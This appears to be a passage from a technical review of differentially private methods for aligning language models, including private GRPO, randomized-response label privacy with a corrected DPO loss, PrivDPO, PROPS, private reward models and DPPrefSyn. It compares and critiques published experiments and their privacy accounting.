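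Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with LoRA at ε = 8, on maths problems whose answers a program could check. To find out whether the rewards were responsible for any improvement, they ran a control with the same generation, clipping and noise but set every advantage to zero. Accuracy on new problems was:

| Benchmark | Original model | Control without rewards | Private GRPO | Gain over control (95% interval) |
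|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 49.1% | 48.9% | 51.6% | 2.65 points (1.79 to 3.51) |
| GSM8K | 70.7% | 71.1% | 74.3% | 3.24 points (1.61 to 4.89) |

The gain over the control was positive in all four training runs on each benchmark.

About half of the gain on MATH came from formatting. The standard scorer accepts only boxed answers, and training taught the model to box more of its answers. When Zhao and colleagues also accepted correct answers without a box, the gain fell to 1.34 points, with an interval from 0.54 to 2.14. Private GRPO made almost no difference on problems the original model had already answered in the right format. The GSM8K scorer never required a box, so boxing more answers can't explain the result on that benchmark.

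Formatting mattered even more on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions. Private GRPO raised the score by 24.7 points under the strict scorer, but mostly because the scorer could now extract the model's answers. With a more tolerant scorer, the gain over the control was 4.26 points. Zhao and colleagues chose the tolerant scorer after seeing some of the strict results, so the 4.26-point gain is weaker evidence than the gain on GSM8K.

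Private SFT with the same budget didn't measurably improve the model on either maths benchmark, even when it trained on full worked solutions. On CommonsenseQA, where the target was a four-token statement of the correct option, it did as well as private GRPO. A likely reason is that most of the clipped gradient from a long solution comes from the wording of the derivation rather than the answer.

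A budget of ε = 8 guarantees little protection against an attacker who already strongly suspects that a record was in the training data, and Zhao and colleagues didn't run a membership attack to measure how much still leaks. But runs on MATH with the noise level for ε = 1 lost only 0.57 points, with an interval from a loss of 1.19 to a gain of 0.06. A much stronger guarantee may therefore be practical on that task, though the model had little left to learn there.

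The proof holds however the rewards are produced, as long as each prompt's gradient depends only on that prompt and the current model. An RLHF developer could therefore replace the checking program with a reward model, provided the reward model's training data was public or its training was private. The guarantee would still cover only one prompt. To give the same protection to someone who had asked about lithium in ten prompts, the developer would have to combine the gradients from all ten before clipping.

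## Training with private preference labels

A developer doesn't need DP-SGD when the prompts and responses are public and only the preference labels are private. Suppose a woman had posted a question about lithium and both of the model's answers on a public forum. Only her choice between the answers would still be private, so the developer could randomize that one bit and leave the rest of the data and the training unchanged.

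A training procedure satisfies label differential privacy (DP) at ε if reversing any one recorded choice changes the probability of any set of resulting models by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback* (Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan, 2023) distinguishes two versions. In the central version, the developer holds the true labels and limits what the trained model reveals about them. In the local version, each annotator's device randomizes the label before sending it, so the developer never sees the true one.

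### Randomized response and its bias

Randomized response keeps each label with probability $e^{\varepsilon}/(1+e^{\varepsilon})$ and flips it with probability $p=1/(1+e^{\varepsilon})$. At ε = 1, it keeps about 73% of labels. A recorded click on B is then about 2.7 times as likely if the person clicked B as if they clicked A, which is the largest ratio that ε = 1 allows.

The developer needs to randomize the labels only once. Because post-processing preserves differential privacy, the developer can then use the noisy labels for any number of training passes, trial runs and finished models within the same privacy budget. This includes ordinary SFT on whichever response the noisy label marks as chosen. The guarantee no longer holds if the developer goes back to the true labels, even to choose the best model on a validation set.

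Randomly flipping labels biases training. If 90% of people prefer B, only 68% of the labels favour B after randomized response at ε = 1, because $0.731\times0.9+0.269\times0.1=0.685$. A model that fits these labels perfectly will still favour B, but it will underestimate people's preference for B, however many labels it is trained on. In DPO, the gap between the two log-ratios, multiplied by β, would settle at 0.78 instead of 2.20.

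In a simple survey, the analyst can easily correct for the noise. If the true share of labels for B is $s$, the noisy share is $p+(1-2p)s$, so the analyst subtracts $p$ from the noisy share and divides by $1-2p$ to recover $s$. This gives $(0.685-0.269)/0.462=0.9$.

### Correcting the DPO loss

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, found the equivalent correction for DPO. They wanted to make training robust to annotators' mistakes, but the same method works when the developer flips labels on purpose. It even works better, because the developer knows the flip probability exactly. Let $\mathcal{L}$ be the ordinary DPO loss on a pair with its noisy label, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{rev}}$ the loss on the same pair with the label reversed. The corrected loss is

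$$\hat{\mathcal{L}}=\frac{(1-p)\,\mathcal{L}-p\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rev}}}{1-2p}.$$

The average of the corrected loss over the random flip equals the ordinary loss on the true label. In the earlier lithium example, the ordinary loss was 0.371 if the woman clicked B and 1.171 if she clicked A. Suppose she clicked B. Randomized response at ε = 1 keeps that label with probability 0.731 and flips it to A with probability 0.269, so the ordinary loss averages 0.586 instead of 0.371. The corrected loss is −0.094 when the label stays at B and 1.637 when it flips to A, so its average is $0.731\times(-0.094)+0.269\times1.637=0.371$.

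The formula has a simpler form. Write $m=\beta[h_\theta(y_w)-h_\theta(y_l)]$ for the quantity inside the sigmoid in the DPO loss, computed with the noisy label. Then

$$\hat{\mathcal{L}}=-\log\sigma(m)-\frac{m}{e^{\varepsilon}-1}.$$

The correction therefore adds one term to the usual loss. In Python:

```python
import math, random
import torch.nn.functional as F

rng = random.SystemRandom()

def randomize(chosen, rejected, eps):      # once, before training
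    keep = rng.random() < 1 / (1 + math.exp(-eps))
    return (chosen, rejected) if keep else (rejected, chosen)

def corrected_dpo_loss(m, eps):
    return -F.logsigmoid(m) - m / math.expm1(eps)
```

This differs from label smoothing, sometimes called conservative DPO, which adds the reversed loss instead of subtracting it. Smoothing lowers the model's confidence in every label, so it doesn't remove the bias.

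The extra term also lets the loss on a single record fall without limit as $m$ grows, so a large model that sees the same noisy labels many times can keep lowering its loss by memorizing them, including the flipped ones. Extra passes over the data cause no further privacy loss, but they can make the model worse. The developer can watch for this by computing the corrected loss on held-out pairs whose labels have also been randomized.

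Chowdhury and colleagues tested the correction on IMDB film reviews, flipping 40% of the labels on 10,000 pairs, the rate that randomized response uses at ε = 0.41. GPT-2 Large then wrote reviews, and a sentiment classifier scored them:

| Training on labels with 40% flipped | DPO | Reward model and PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Label smoothing | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Corrected loss | 0.99 | 0.94 |
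| Ordinary loss on clean labels | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The correction clearly helped both reward models and DPO. But this task makes noise look less harmful than it usually is, because the model only needs to learn that people want positive reviews, and the experiment left out pairs with nearly equal sentiment scores.

### What the noise costs in data

The correction removes the bias but not the randomness. By the error bound for robust DPO, a developer needs roughly $1/(1-2p)^2$ times as many labels to reach the same quality as with clean ones. With the flip probability of randomized response, this factor is

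$$\left(\frac{e^{\varepsilon}+1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1}\right)^2.$$

HH-RLHF has about 161,000 pairs. The last column shows how many clean labels would be worth about as much as 161,000 noisy ones:

| ε | Labels kept | Data needed | Clean labels of equal value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 401 times | 400 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 17 times | 9,700 |
| 1 | 73% | 4.7 times | 34,000 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.7 times | 93,000 |
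| 4 | 98% | 1.08 times | 150,000 |

The factor is accurate only for estimating a preference on which people are evenly split. If 90% of them agree, estimating that share with the same precision at ε = 1 takes about 11 times as many labels, rather than 4.7 times. However, a developer who only wants to know which answer most people prefer needs far fewer labels when nearly everyone agrees.

Training with private labels takes more data when people choose among more than two answers. For $K$ answers, the version of randomized response that Chowdhury and colleagues analyse keeps the true choice with probability $e^{\varepsilon}/(e^{\varepsilon}+K-1)$ and otherwise picks one of the others at random. With four answers and ε = 1, it keeps the true choice 48% of the time. The factor in their error bound rises from 2.2 for two answers to 3.3 for four, which corresponds to about 11 times as much data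 as without noise. The four-way choice has to be randomized as a whole because, if it is split into three pairs, the pairs together reveal the chosen answer.

### PrivDPO: one random number for each pair

PrivDPO, which Jiang and colleagues introduced in August 2026, starts from the gradient instead of the label. The gradient of the DPO loss on one pair, given in the previous section, has the form $-\beta\psi v$. Here ψ is the probability that the current policy implies for the wrong choice, and $v$ is the gradient of the gap between the two log-ratios, $h_\theta(y_w)-h_\theta(y_l)$. Now reverse the label. The two responses trade places, so $v$ becomes $-v$, and ψ becomes $1-\psi$. The new gradient is

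$$-\beta(1-\psi)(-v)=-\beta(\psi-1)v.$$

Both gradients lie on the same line, and anyone with the text and the model can compute its direction. The label determines only whether the coefficient of $v$ is based on ψ or ψ − 1, so the developer can hide the label by randomizing that one number, even in a model with 32 billion weights.

PrivDPO replaces ψ with

$$\tilde\psi=\begin{cases}\psi+\dfrac{1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1} & \text{with probability } \dfrac{e^{\varepsilon}}{e^{\varepsilon}+1},\\[2ex] \psi-1-\dfrac{1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1} & \text{with probability } \dfrac{1}{e^{\varepsilon}+1}.\end{cases}$$

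If the annotator had chosen the other answer, the same two gradients would be possible, with their probabilities swapped. Either gradient is therefore at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times as likely under one choice as under the other, so using the pair once satisfies label DP. The average of $\tilde\psi$ is ψ, so the noise adds no bias.

In the lithium example, ψ was 0.31. At ε = 1, PrivDPO uses 0.89 with probability 73% and −1.27 with probability 27%. The negative value pushes the policy towards the answer she rejected, and more strongly than usual. The standard deviation is 0.96 for one pair, but averaging over a batch of 64 pairs reduces it to 0.12, even if all their gradients point along the same line.

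Multiplying a pair's loss by $\tilde\psi/\psi$ has the same effect as changing its gradient directly, so the developer doesn't have to compute or store a separate gradient for each pair. PrivDPO therefore works with ordinary software for training large models and takes almost no extra time.

### PrivDPO is randomized response with the corrected loss

The gradient of the corrected loss on a noisy label is the ordinary DPO gradient with $1/(e^{\varepsilon}-1)$ added to ψ. If randomized response keeps the true label, the number in front of $v$ is therefore

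$$\psi+\frac{1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1}.$$

If it flips the label, ψ becomes $1-\psi$ and $v$ changes sign, so the number is

$$-\left(1-\psi+\frac{1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1}\right)=\psi-1-\frac{1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1}.$$

PrivDPO has the same two values, with the same probabilities. In the notation of robust DPO, the added term is $p/(1-2p)$, which equals $1/(e^{\varepsilon}-1)$ when $p=1/(e^{\varepsilon}+1)$. For a single pass over the data, the two methods produce the same distribution of updates and therefore of trained models.

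Jiang and colleagues neither cite nor test robust DPO. Their randomized-response baseline uses the ordinary, biased DPO loss. The algebra shows that a corrected loss on flipped labels also removes the bias, although they argue that processing the flipped labels afterwards isn't enough and that the correction requires working on ψ inside the DPO loss. PrivDPO's advantage over their baseline is therefore evidence for correcting the bias, not for a new kind of noise.

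The two versions differ when training takes more than one pass. PrivDPO draws a new random number each time it uses a pair, so three passes at ε = 1 give a total of ε = 3. An attacker who sees the checkpoints could in principle average the noise away. Randomly flipping the labels only once keeps the total at ε = 1. A developer can get the same result from PrivDPO by storing one coin toss for each pair and reusing it, but that is randomized response. Jiang and colleagues used one pass in all their experiments, so their stated budgets are correct.

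Flipping the labels first has two further advantages. It can be done on the annotator's device, whereas PrivDPO needs the true label during training. It also avoids dividing by ψ, which can cause numerical problems when the policy assigns the recorded choice a probability close to 1.

### Results with models of 3 to 32 billion parameters

Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models of four sizes on HH-RLHF at ε = 0.5. Accuracy is the share of test pairs where training raised the chosen response's log-probability more than the rejected one's. The margin is the average of $m$ over test pairs with their true labels.

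| Model size | Accuracy, randomized response with ordinary loss | Accuracy, PrivDPO | Margin, randomized response with ordinary loss | Margin, PrivDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 58.6% | 59.4% | 0.040 | 0.154 |
| 7B | 58.9% | 63.2% | 0.085 | 0.383 |
| 14B | 59.1% | 65.6% | 0.081 | 0.388 |
| 32B | 55.5% | 65.2% | 0.056 | 0.358 |

These results show that label-private DPO can learn from human preferences at a model size where DP-SGD would be very hard to run. The comparison gives no accuracy for ordinary DPO above 3B parameters, so it doesn't show how much accuracy the larger models lost by keeping the labels private.

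In tests on models of about three billion parameters, covering three model families and three datasets, PrivDPO was 0.2 to 2.7 percentage points less accurate than ordinary DPO at ε = 1, and 0.9 to 5.6 points less accurate at ε = 0.5. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, PrivDPO's answers won 40% to 50% of comparisons with ordinary DPO's at ε = 0.5. Most of these figures come from one random seed, so differences of about a point mean little.

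The margins exaggerate PrivDPO's advantage over randomized response. When margins are small, the bias from randomized response should shrink them to about $1-2p$ of their unbiased size, which is 24% at ε = 0.5 and 46% at ε = 1. On HH-RLHF, the three smaller models' margins under randomized response were 24% to 26% of PrivDPO's at ε = 0.5, and about 35% to 40% at ε = 1. Much of the difference is therefore in the scale of the margins. A developer could partly undo it by lowering β, which lets the policy move further from the reference model for the same preference. Jiang and colleagues used β = 0.1 throughout and didn't tune it for each method.

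Accuracy doesn't depend on scale, and PrivDPO's lead in accuracy at ε = 1 was smaller, at 0.4 to 3.3 points across the nine comparisons. The 10-point lead at 32B may partly reflect a bad run of the baseline, which did worse at 32B than at 3B.

In most comparisons, PrivDPO also beat two general-purpose methods for adding unbiased noise to a number. Those methods hide any value between −1 and 1, whereas changing the label can only change ψ to ψ − 1. At ε = 1, PrivDPO's noise has about a fifth of the variance of Duchi's mechanism, one of the two methods.

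### PROPS: letting a private model help with the labels

A model trained on noisy labels may predict people's choices better than the labels themselves record them. Teku, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *PROPS*, built a training method on this idea:

1. Flip the labels with randomized response and split the pairs into two halves.
2. Train a first model on the first half with DPO.
3. Have this model choose the better response in each pair of the second half.
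4. Combine the model's choices with the noisy human labels, and continue training on the result.

Every step after the flipping is post-processing, so the second half needs no extra budget.

To combine the two labels, the developer needs the model's error rate $\gamma$. The noisy labels make it possible to estimate this without looking at the true ones. If the model's errors are independent of the flips, the two labels disagree at a rate of $\mu=\gamma(1-p)+p(1-\gamma)$, so

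$$\gamma=\frac{\mu-p}{1-2p}.$$

For example, if the two labels disagree on 45% of pairs at ε = 1, the model's error rate is about 39%. PROPS then picks whichever true label would make the two observed labels most likely.

This combination does less than it seems to. With only two votes and one error rate for each source, the most likely label is always the one from the more reliable source. Teku and colleagues show this in their appendix. PROPS therefore ignores one of the two sources completely. They report the first model's true error rate in one experiment, which shows what happens at each budget:

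| ε | Errors from random flips | Errors by the first model | Label that PROPS uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 47.5% | 41.3% | The model's |
| 0.5 | 37.8% | 40.2% | The noisy human label |
| 1 | 26.9% | 36.6% | The noisy human label |
| 2 | 11.9% | 36.2% | The noisy human label |

At ε = 0.5 and above, the second stage in this experiment amounts to ordinary randomized response. At ε = 0.1, the model trains on its own predictions and uses the second half of the human labels only to estimate its error rate. That estimate is poor with small datasets. With 1,000 pairs in the second half, its standard error at ε = 0.1 is about 0.3, so whether PROPS uses the model's predictions or the human labels is largely random.

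GPT-4 compared answers from models trained with PROPS and models trained with randomized response. On the AlpacaEval prompts, it rated the PROPS answers at least as good 47% to 55% of the time at ε = 0.1, and 59% to 86% at ε = 0.5 and 1. If the error rates in the table are typical, the larger gains came at privacy budgets where PROPS didn't change the labels. Those gains could be due to splitting the training into two stages, different learning rates for some models, or chance. Because ties count as successes, 50% doesn't mean the methods are equal. On a second dataset, about truthfulness, the rates ranged from 46% to 72%.

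Teku and colleagues also prove an error bound that improves when the first model makes fewer mistakes than the random flips. The bound treats the model's mistakes as independent, but a model tends to repeat the same mistake on similar texts, so training on more of its own labels won't average that mistake away. The bound also counts only the second half of the data, so by the same formula the model must be considerably more accurate than the flipped labels before PROPS beats randomized response on all the data.

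Teku and colleagues tested PROPS on models with at most one billion parameters and preference datasets of at most about 2,000 pairs. PROPS did worse with three stages than with two at ε = 0.5 and 1. Jiang and colleagues note that PROPS runs SFT without privacy on part of the data, so its guarantee doesn't cover the choices in that part. Teku and colleagues also didn't compare PROPS with the simpler method of training on all the flipped labels with the corrected loss, which should be the baseline for any method of this kind.

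The idea behind PROPS could still be useful if the model gave a separate confidence for each pair. At ε = 1, a noisy label for A multiplies the odds on A by 2.7. If the model gives B a probability of 60%, the label lowers it to 36%, but if the model gives B 95%, the label lowers it only to 87%. The model's prediction would then override the noisy label only on pairs where its confidence is high.

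### Labels from surveys

Surveys also produce private labels, usually ratings on a scale rather than choices between two responses. In October 2026, Qi and colleagues compared randomized response, the exponential mechanism and DP-SGD on the World Values Survey. They trained a model to predict the median answer to each question among a region's respondents. Randomized response perturbs the median after the developer calculates it. The exponential mechanism instead draws an answer $k$ at random with probability proportional to $e^{\varepsilon c_k/2}$, where $c_k$ is the number of people who gave that answer.

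Randomized response had the lowest error at most budgets. These are the best results for Qwen3.5-9B, where an error of 1 means being wrong by the full length of the scale:

| Method | Lowest error | ε at that error |
|---|---|---|
| No privacy | 0.092 | none |
| Randomized response | 0.089 | 16 |
| Exponential mechanism | 0.129 | 32 |
| DP-SGD | 0.145 | 513 |

Randomized response almost certainly left every label unchanged at ε = 16, so its result is effectively a result without privacy. On a four-point scale, the chance of changing a label at that ε is about one in three million, and the training set had only 1,500 labels. Qi and colleagues note that randomized response becomes practically the same as ordinary training at ε = 9.

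They also tested the methods on GlobalOpinionQA, a dataset of people's answers to opinion questions in different countries. They measured how closely the model's distribution of answers matched people's, where 1 is a perfect match. The score was 0.69 before training and 0.84 after training without privacy. Training with randomized response raised it to 0.75 at ε = 1, about 40% of the improvement without privacy, and to 0.84 at ε = 5.

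These budgets can understate the privacy loss because they apply to one training record. For the World Values Survey, a language model rewrote each of 94 questions 20 times, and all versions of a question had the same answer. Randomized response perturbs each version's label separately, so a budget of ε = 1 per record becomes ε = 20 for the answer. An attacker who saw the 20 noisy labels for a four-point question could pick the most common one and be right about nine times in ten. The developer can avoid this by randomizing the answer once and copying the noisy answer to every version.

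The mechanisms also protect different things at the same ε. Randomized response hides the region's median answer, while the exponential mechanism hides one respondent's contribution to the count. If 520 people chose one answer and 480 another, the exponential mechanism at ε = 1 makes the more popular answer $e^{20}$ times as likely. This hides one person's answer but not the region's opinion. A lower error at the same ε therefore doesn't show that one mechanism uses its privacy budget better.

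The exponential mechanism is at a disadvantage partly because, with a large privacy budget, it returns the most common answer, which worked much worse as a training label than the median even without privacy protection. Randomized response also has a weakness when the answers form a scale, because it is as likely to change "very often" to "not at all often" as to "fairly often".

### What the theory guarantees

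The reward-estimation theory shows that the price of local label privacy is unavoidable, at least in a simple model. Chowdhury and colleagues assume that a response's score is a weighted sum of $d$ known features, such as the values in a language model's last hidden layer. With $n$ noisy labels and the corrected loss, the error in the estimated weights $\hat\theta$ is, with high probability, at most about

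$$\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|\;\lesssim\;\frac{1}{\gamma}\cdot\frac{e^{\varepsilon}+1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}.$$

The norm gives more weight to directions in which the data vary more. In this bound, γ depends on the largest possible gap between two scores. The factor $1/\gamma$ is about 10 if scores can differ by at most 2, and about 150 if they can differ by 5. Chowdhury and colleagues also prove that no method that receives only locally private labels can have an expected squared error below the order of

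$$\frac{d}{n}+\frac{d}{(e^{\varepsilon}-1)^2\,n}.$$

So a cleverer local method could improve the constants, but not the way the error depends on the budget and the number of labels.

In the central version, where a trusted developer holds the true labels, the extra error from privacy can in principle shrink in proportion to $1/(\varepsilon n)$ at small ε, instead of the local version's $1/(\varepsilon\sqrt{n})$. With 100,000 labels, that makes the extra error about 300 times smaller, before accounting for constants and the number of features. Chowdhury and colleagues achieve this rate by adding one random term to the whole training objective, but their proof requires the exact minimum of that objective, which language model training never reaches. PrivDPO also leaves the true labels with the developer, but it still has the local version's larger error because it randomizes every pair separately.

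For policies, the robust DPO analysis bounds how far the average reward falls short of the best possible:

$$\text{shortfall}\;\lesssim\;\frac{\sqrt{\kappa}}{\gamma\beta(1-2p)}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}.$$

The number κ is large if the SFT model rarely writes the kinds of responses that some other policy would. This bound covers policies whose log-probabilities are linear in known features. For neural networks, the corresponding bound on the weights contains terms that don't vanish as the amount of data grows. It supports using the data factor of $1/(1-2p)^2$ as a guide, but it can't be used to predict the quality of a particular language model.

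Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025) need weaker assumptions in *Square χPO*. They replace the logarithmic loss with a squared one. Write a choice as $z=1$ for B and $z=-1$ for A, and its noisy version as $\tilde z$. Multiplying $\tilde z$ by $c=(e^{\varepsilon}+1)/(e^{\varepsilon}-1)$ makes it right on average, so the policy can train on

$$\big(2P_\theta(B\succ A)-1-c\,\tilde z\big)^2,$$

where $P_\theta(B\succ A)$ is the probability of preferring B that the policy implies. This loss can't fall below zero, so it avoids the unlimited rewards that the corrected logarithmic loss offers for memorizing a noisy label. The method also adds a stronger penalty than KL for making a response much more likely than the reference model does. Its guarantee then requires the data to cover only the responses of the policy used for comparison, not those of every possible policy. Jiang and colleagues object that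 the paper's construction with the exponential mechanism is hard to apply to models with billions of parameters. That objection doesn't affect the squared loss on flipped labels, which developers can minimize like any other loss.

The KL penalty in RLHF also changes how fast the error falls. On the objective with the penalty, a policy π falls short of the best policy $\pi^*$ by exactly $\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi^*)$, averaged over prompts. For two similar policies, this divergence grows with the square of the difference between their implied rewards. An error of order $c\sqrt{d/n}$ in the rewards therefore leads to a shortfall of order

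$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\frac{e^{\varepsilon}+1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1}\right)^2\frac{d}{n},$$

if the data cover the relevant responses well. A hundred times as many labels reduce this shortfall a hundredfold instead of tenfold. The relative price of privacy stays the same, though, since reaching a given shortfall at ε = 1 still takes about 4.7 times as many labels.

### When one person gives many labels

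All of these methods protect one label at a time. As the example of the annotator with 67 labels showed, a person's labels can still reveal their general leaning when randomized response hides each individual choice. Protecting all of a person's labels together requires a smaller privacy budget for each one, and adding more labels can then make the results worse.

Suppose $n$ people give $m$ labels each, and the developer wants a total budget of ε per person. Under simple composition, each label gets $\varepsilon/m$. For small budgets, the noise factor $c$ is then about $2m/\varepsilon$, and with $nm$ labels the error is proportional to

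$$\frac{2m}{\varepsilon}\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt{nm}}=\frac{2}{\varepsilon}\sqrt{\frac{m}{n}}.$$

The error grows with $m$ because the extra noise outweighs the extra labels. Zhang, Lei and colleagues proved a bound for randomized response in which the error grows as the square root of $m$.

If a dataset had 3,603 annotators, as Community Alignment does, with 67 labels each and a total privacy budget of ε = 1 per person, using all 241,401 labels would give the developer about as much information as 13 noise-free labels. Keeping only one randomly chosen label per person would give about as much information as 770 noise-free labels.

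Teku and colleagues suggest a more exact way to add up the budgets. If a person gives $k$ labels at ε each, their total is

$$k\varepsilon^2+\varepsilon\sqrt{2k\log(1/\delta)}.$$

For 67 labels at ε = 0.1 and $\delta=10^{-5}$, this gives a total ε of 4.6 instead of 6.7. To keep the total at 1, each label could have an ε of about 0.024, and the 241,401 labels would be worth about 36 clean ones, still far below 770. With this accounting, the error no longer grows with $m$, but it doesn't fall either, so a person's extra labels add almost nothing.

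Zhang, Lei and colleagues designed a user-level method, AUP-RLHF, to make those labels useful. It assumes a trusted developer who holds the true labels, and it uses each person's average gradient instead of randomizing every label. If everyone's choices follow the same underlying preferences, the typical differences between these averages shrink like $1/\sqrt{m}$, where $m$ is the number of labels per person. The method checks that the averages are close together, leaves out people who are far from the rest, and adds noise matched to the small remaining differences, so more labels per person allow less noise. In their experiments on sentiment and summarization, it outperformed the existing private methods at the same user-level guarantee.

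The assumption that annotators share preferences is more realistic for summarization than for politics or religion. If annotators disagree deeply, their averages stay far apart no matter how many labels each person gives. The method must then add more noise or leave out people with unusual views. Those people's choices are often the most sensitive, and may be the ones the developer most wanted to learn from.

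## Making one private reward model and reusing it

Training a policy with DP-SGD uses up privacy budget for each new policy. If a developer aligns three language models on the lithium conversation, each at ε = 2, the woman's total is ε = 6. The developer can instead use the budget once, to train a private reward model. Because of post-processing, the developer can then use that reward model to train any number of policies without further privacy loss. The developer can also publish it, which would be risky with an ordinary reward model.

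### What later stages must not touch

This works only if the later stages use no private prompts, responses or labels. If PPO uses private prompts such as the lithium question, the policy needs private training too.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) can expose the preference labels that a private reward model is meant to protect. In *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy*, Wu, Thareja and colleagues (2025) applied randomized response to the labels of 38,821 training pairs from HH-RLHF, trained a reward model on the noisy labels and ran PPO against it. But PPO started from a model they had fine-tuned on 38,821 preferred answers without adding noise. These answers probably came from the same pairs, since the number of SFT validation examples (4,413) also equals the number of validation and test pairs combined. If so, SFT trained the model on every true choice, and the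 stated privacy budget covers the reward model but not the final policy. Fine-tuning on public examples, or on the answers marked as chosen by the noisy labels, would have avoided this.

### A private reward on top of a frozen model

In *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling*, Cho and Sun (2026) protect the whole record, including the question and both answers. Their method has three steps:

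1. Run the question with each answer through a frozen public language model, and keep the final hidden state, a list of 2,048 numbers.
2. Use DP-SGD to train a linear reward, which multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results.
3. For a new question, have the public model write $N$ answers, and return the one with the highest reward.

The last step, called best-of-N, changes the output without training a policy at all.

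A linear reward suits DP-SGD because it has few weights. Cho and Sun's reward has 2,049 weights, while the LoRA adapters in their private DPO baseline have 102,400. With the same clipping limit and noise level, the noise vector for the adapters would be about seven times as long. The reward's gradients, unlike a policy's, also have a known maximum length if the hidden states do, so a developer can choose a clipping limit that rarely distorts them.

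Cho and Sun bound how far the policy implied by the private reward falls short of the best policy. With $n$ pairs, $d$ features and a KL penalty of strength β,

$$\text{shortfall}\;\lesssim\;\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\frac{d}{n}+\frac{d}{n^2\varepsilon^2}\right).$$

The term $d/n$ is the ordinary error from limited data. Privacy adds the other term, which shrinks faster as the dataset grows. They also prove that, with enough data, no private method can improve on these rates by more than constant and logarithmic factors.

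The formula understates the privacy term because it omits logarithmic factors, which multiply that term by about 5,500 at $\delta=10^{-5}$ in the lemma behind the formula. Without them, the privacy term is 8,000 times smaller than the ordinary error with 32,000 pairs and ε = 0.5. The theorem's conditions also imply that, with 2,048 features, a bound holding with 95% probability needs at least 174,000 pairs, more than HH-RLHF contains. The bound shows how the error scales, but we can't use it to predict how much error privacy would add for a particular language model.

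For the experiment on a language model, Cho and Sun used Gemma-2B-IT, with 32,000 HH-RLHF pairs for training and 8,000 for testing. The table gives the share of test pairs in which each method scored the chosen answer higher:

| Method | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private reward model | 58.9% | 59.4% | 59.7% |
| Private reward model, then private policy training | 53.0% | 52.9% | 52.8% |
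| Private DPO | 51.9% | 51.9% | 52.0% |

The private reward model clearly learned something about people's choices. Its lead over the other methods is harder to interpret, because Cho and Sun used the total log-probability of each answer to score the policies those methods trained. This total depends on the answer's length and on what the original model already favoured. DPO trains log-ratios, so log-ratios would have been a fairer test.

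Quadrupling the privacy budget raised the reward model's accuracy by less than a point, so the frozen features probably limited accuracy more than the noise did. Cho and Sun don't report a run without privacy, which would have shown whether this is true.

These figures also don't measure the quality of the answers that users would see. Cho and Sun show best-of-N on only one prompt, which asks for a chief executive's phone number. The method returned an invented number with two or four candidates and a refusal with eight or more.

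### DPPrefSyn: new pairs from public prompts

Gao and Yang presented DPPrefSyn at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. It uses private reward models to build a synthetic preference dataset, which developers can then use with any ordinary training method:

1. **Represent each pair as a vector.** A public embedding model turns the question and chosen answer into one list of numbers, and the question and rejected answer into another. The vector is the first list minus the second.
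2. **Shorten the vectors.** A private version of principal component analysis finds the 20 directions in which the vectors vary most.
3. **Group similar vectors.** A private clustering algorithm sorts them into five clusters.
4. **Learn a reward for each cluster.** DP-SGD trains a linear reward with 20 weights on each cluster.
5. **Label new answers.** A public language model writes five answers to each public prompt. DPPrefSyn picks a cluster at random, with larger clusters more likely, and scores the answers with that cluster's reward. The highest-scoring answer becomes the chosen response and the lowest-scoring one the rejected response, unless their scores differ by less than 0.5.

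At ε = 2, steps 2 and 3 use 0.25 each, which leaves 1.5 for the rewards. The 1.5 doesn't have to be split among the five rewards because each record belongs to only one cluster.

Suppose there are only two directions and a cluster's weights are (2, −1). Among five answers to a public question about coffee, the best has the vector (0.6, 0.1) and scores 1.1, while the worst has (0.2, 0.5) and scores −0.1. The gap is 1.2, so the two answers become a new preference pair. The pair contains none of the woman's words, and differential privacy limits how much her record could have changed the weights.

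The privacy proof leaves out two steps that use private data. The printed algorithm uses the exact number of records in each cluster to set the probabilities in step 5, and the developer discards clusters that are too small. Adding noise of a few dozen records to each count would probably fix this with little effect on the results, since HH-RLHF has 160,800 pairs. The guarantee also has the same weak δ as the first private RLHF pipeline, one divided by the number of records.

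### Why synthetic pairs can beat real ones

Gao and Yang trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, and had GPT-4o compare its answers with the preferred answers in each test set. These are the shares of comparisons it won:

| Training | OpenAssistant | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 12.1% | 11.6% |
| Real pairs, no privacy | 8.2% | 38.7% | 64.5% |
| Real pairs, ε = 2 | 6.2% | 37.0% | 62.0% |
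| Synthetic data, ε = 2, SFT only | 9.1% | 55.2% | 62.5% |
| Synthetic data, ε = 2, SFT and DPO | 11.0% | 56.5% | 68.5% |

On HH-RLHF, training on synthetic data at ε = 2 beat even training on the real pairs without privacy, by 18 points. Most of this advantage was already present after SFT, and DPO on the synthetic pairs added only 1.3 points. The likely reason is that an already aligned Llama chat model wrote the synthetic answers, so Pythia was learning to imitate a better model. A preferred answer in HH-RLHF only had to be better than one alternative.

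Changing the model that wrote the answers had a much larger effect than changing the privacy budget. These are the results on OpenAssistant at ε = 4:

| Model trained | Real pairs | Synthetic, answers by Qwen-3-4B | Synthetic, answers by Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-4B | 54.9% | 86.5% | 51.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 30.1% | 36.2% | 36.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 45.8% | 60.3% | 42.3% |

With Llama's answers, synthetic data did worse than private training on real pairs for two of the three models. Removing the privacy noise improved the synthetic results by less than two points.

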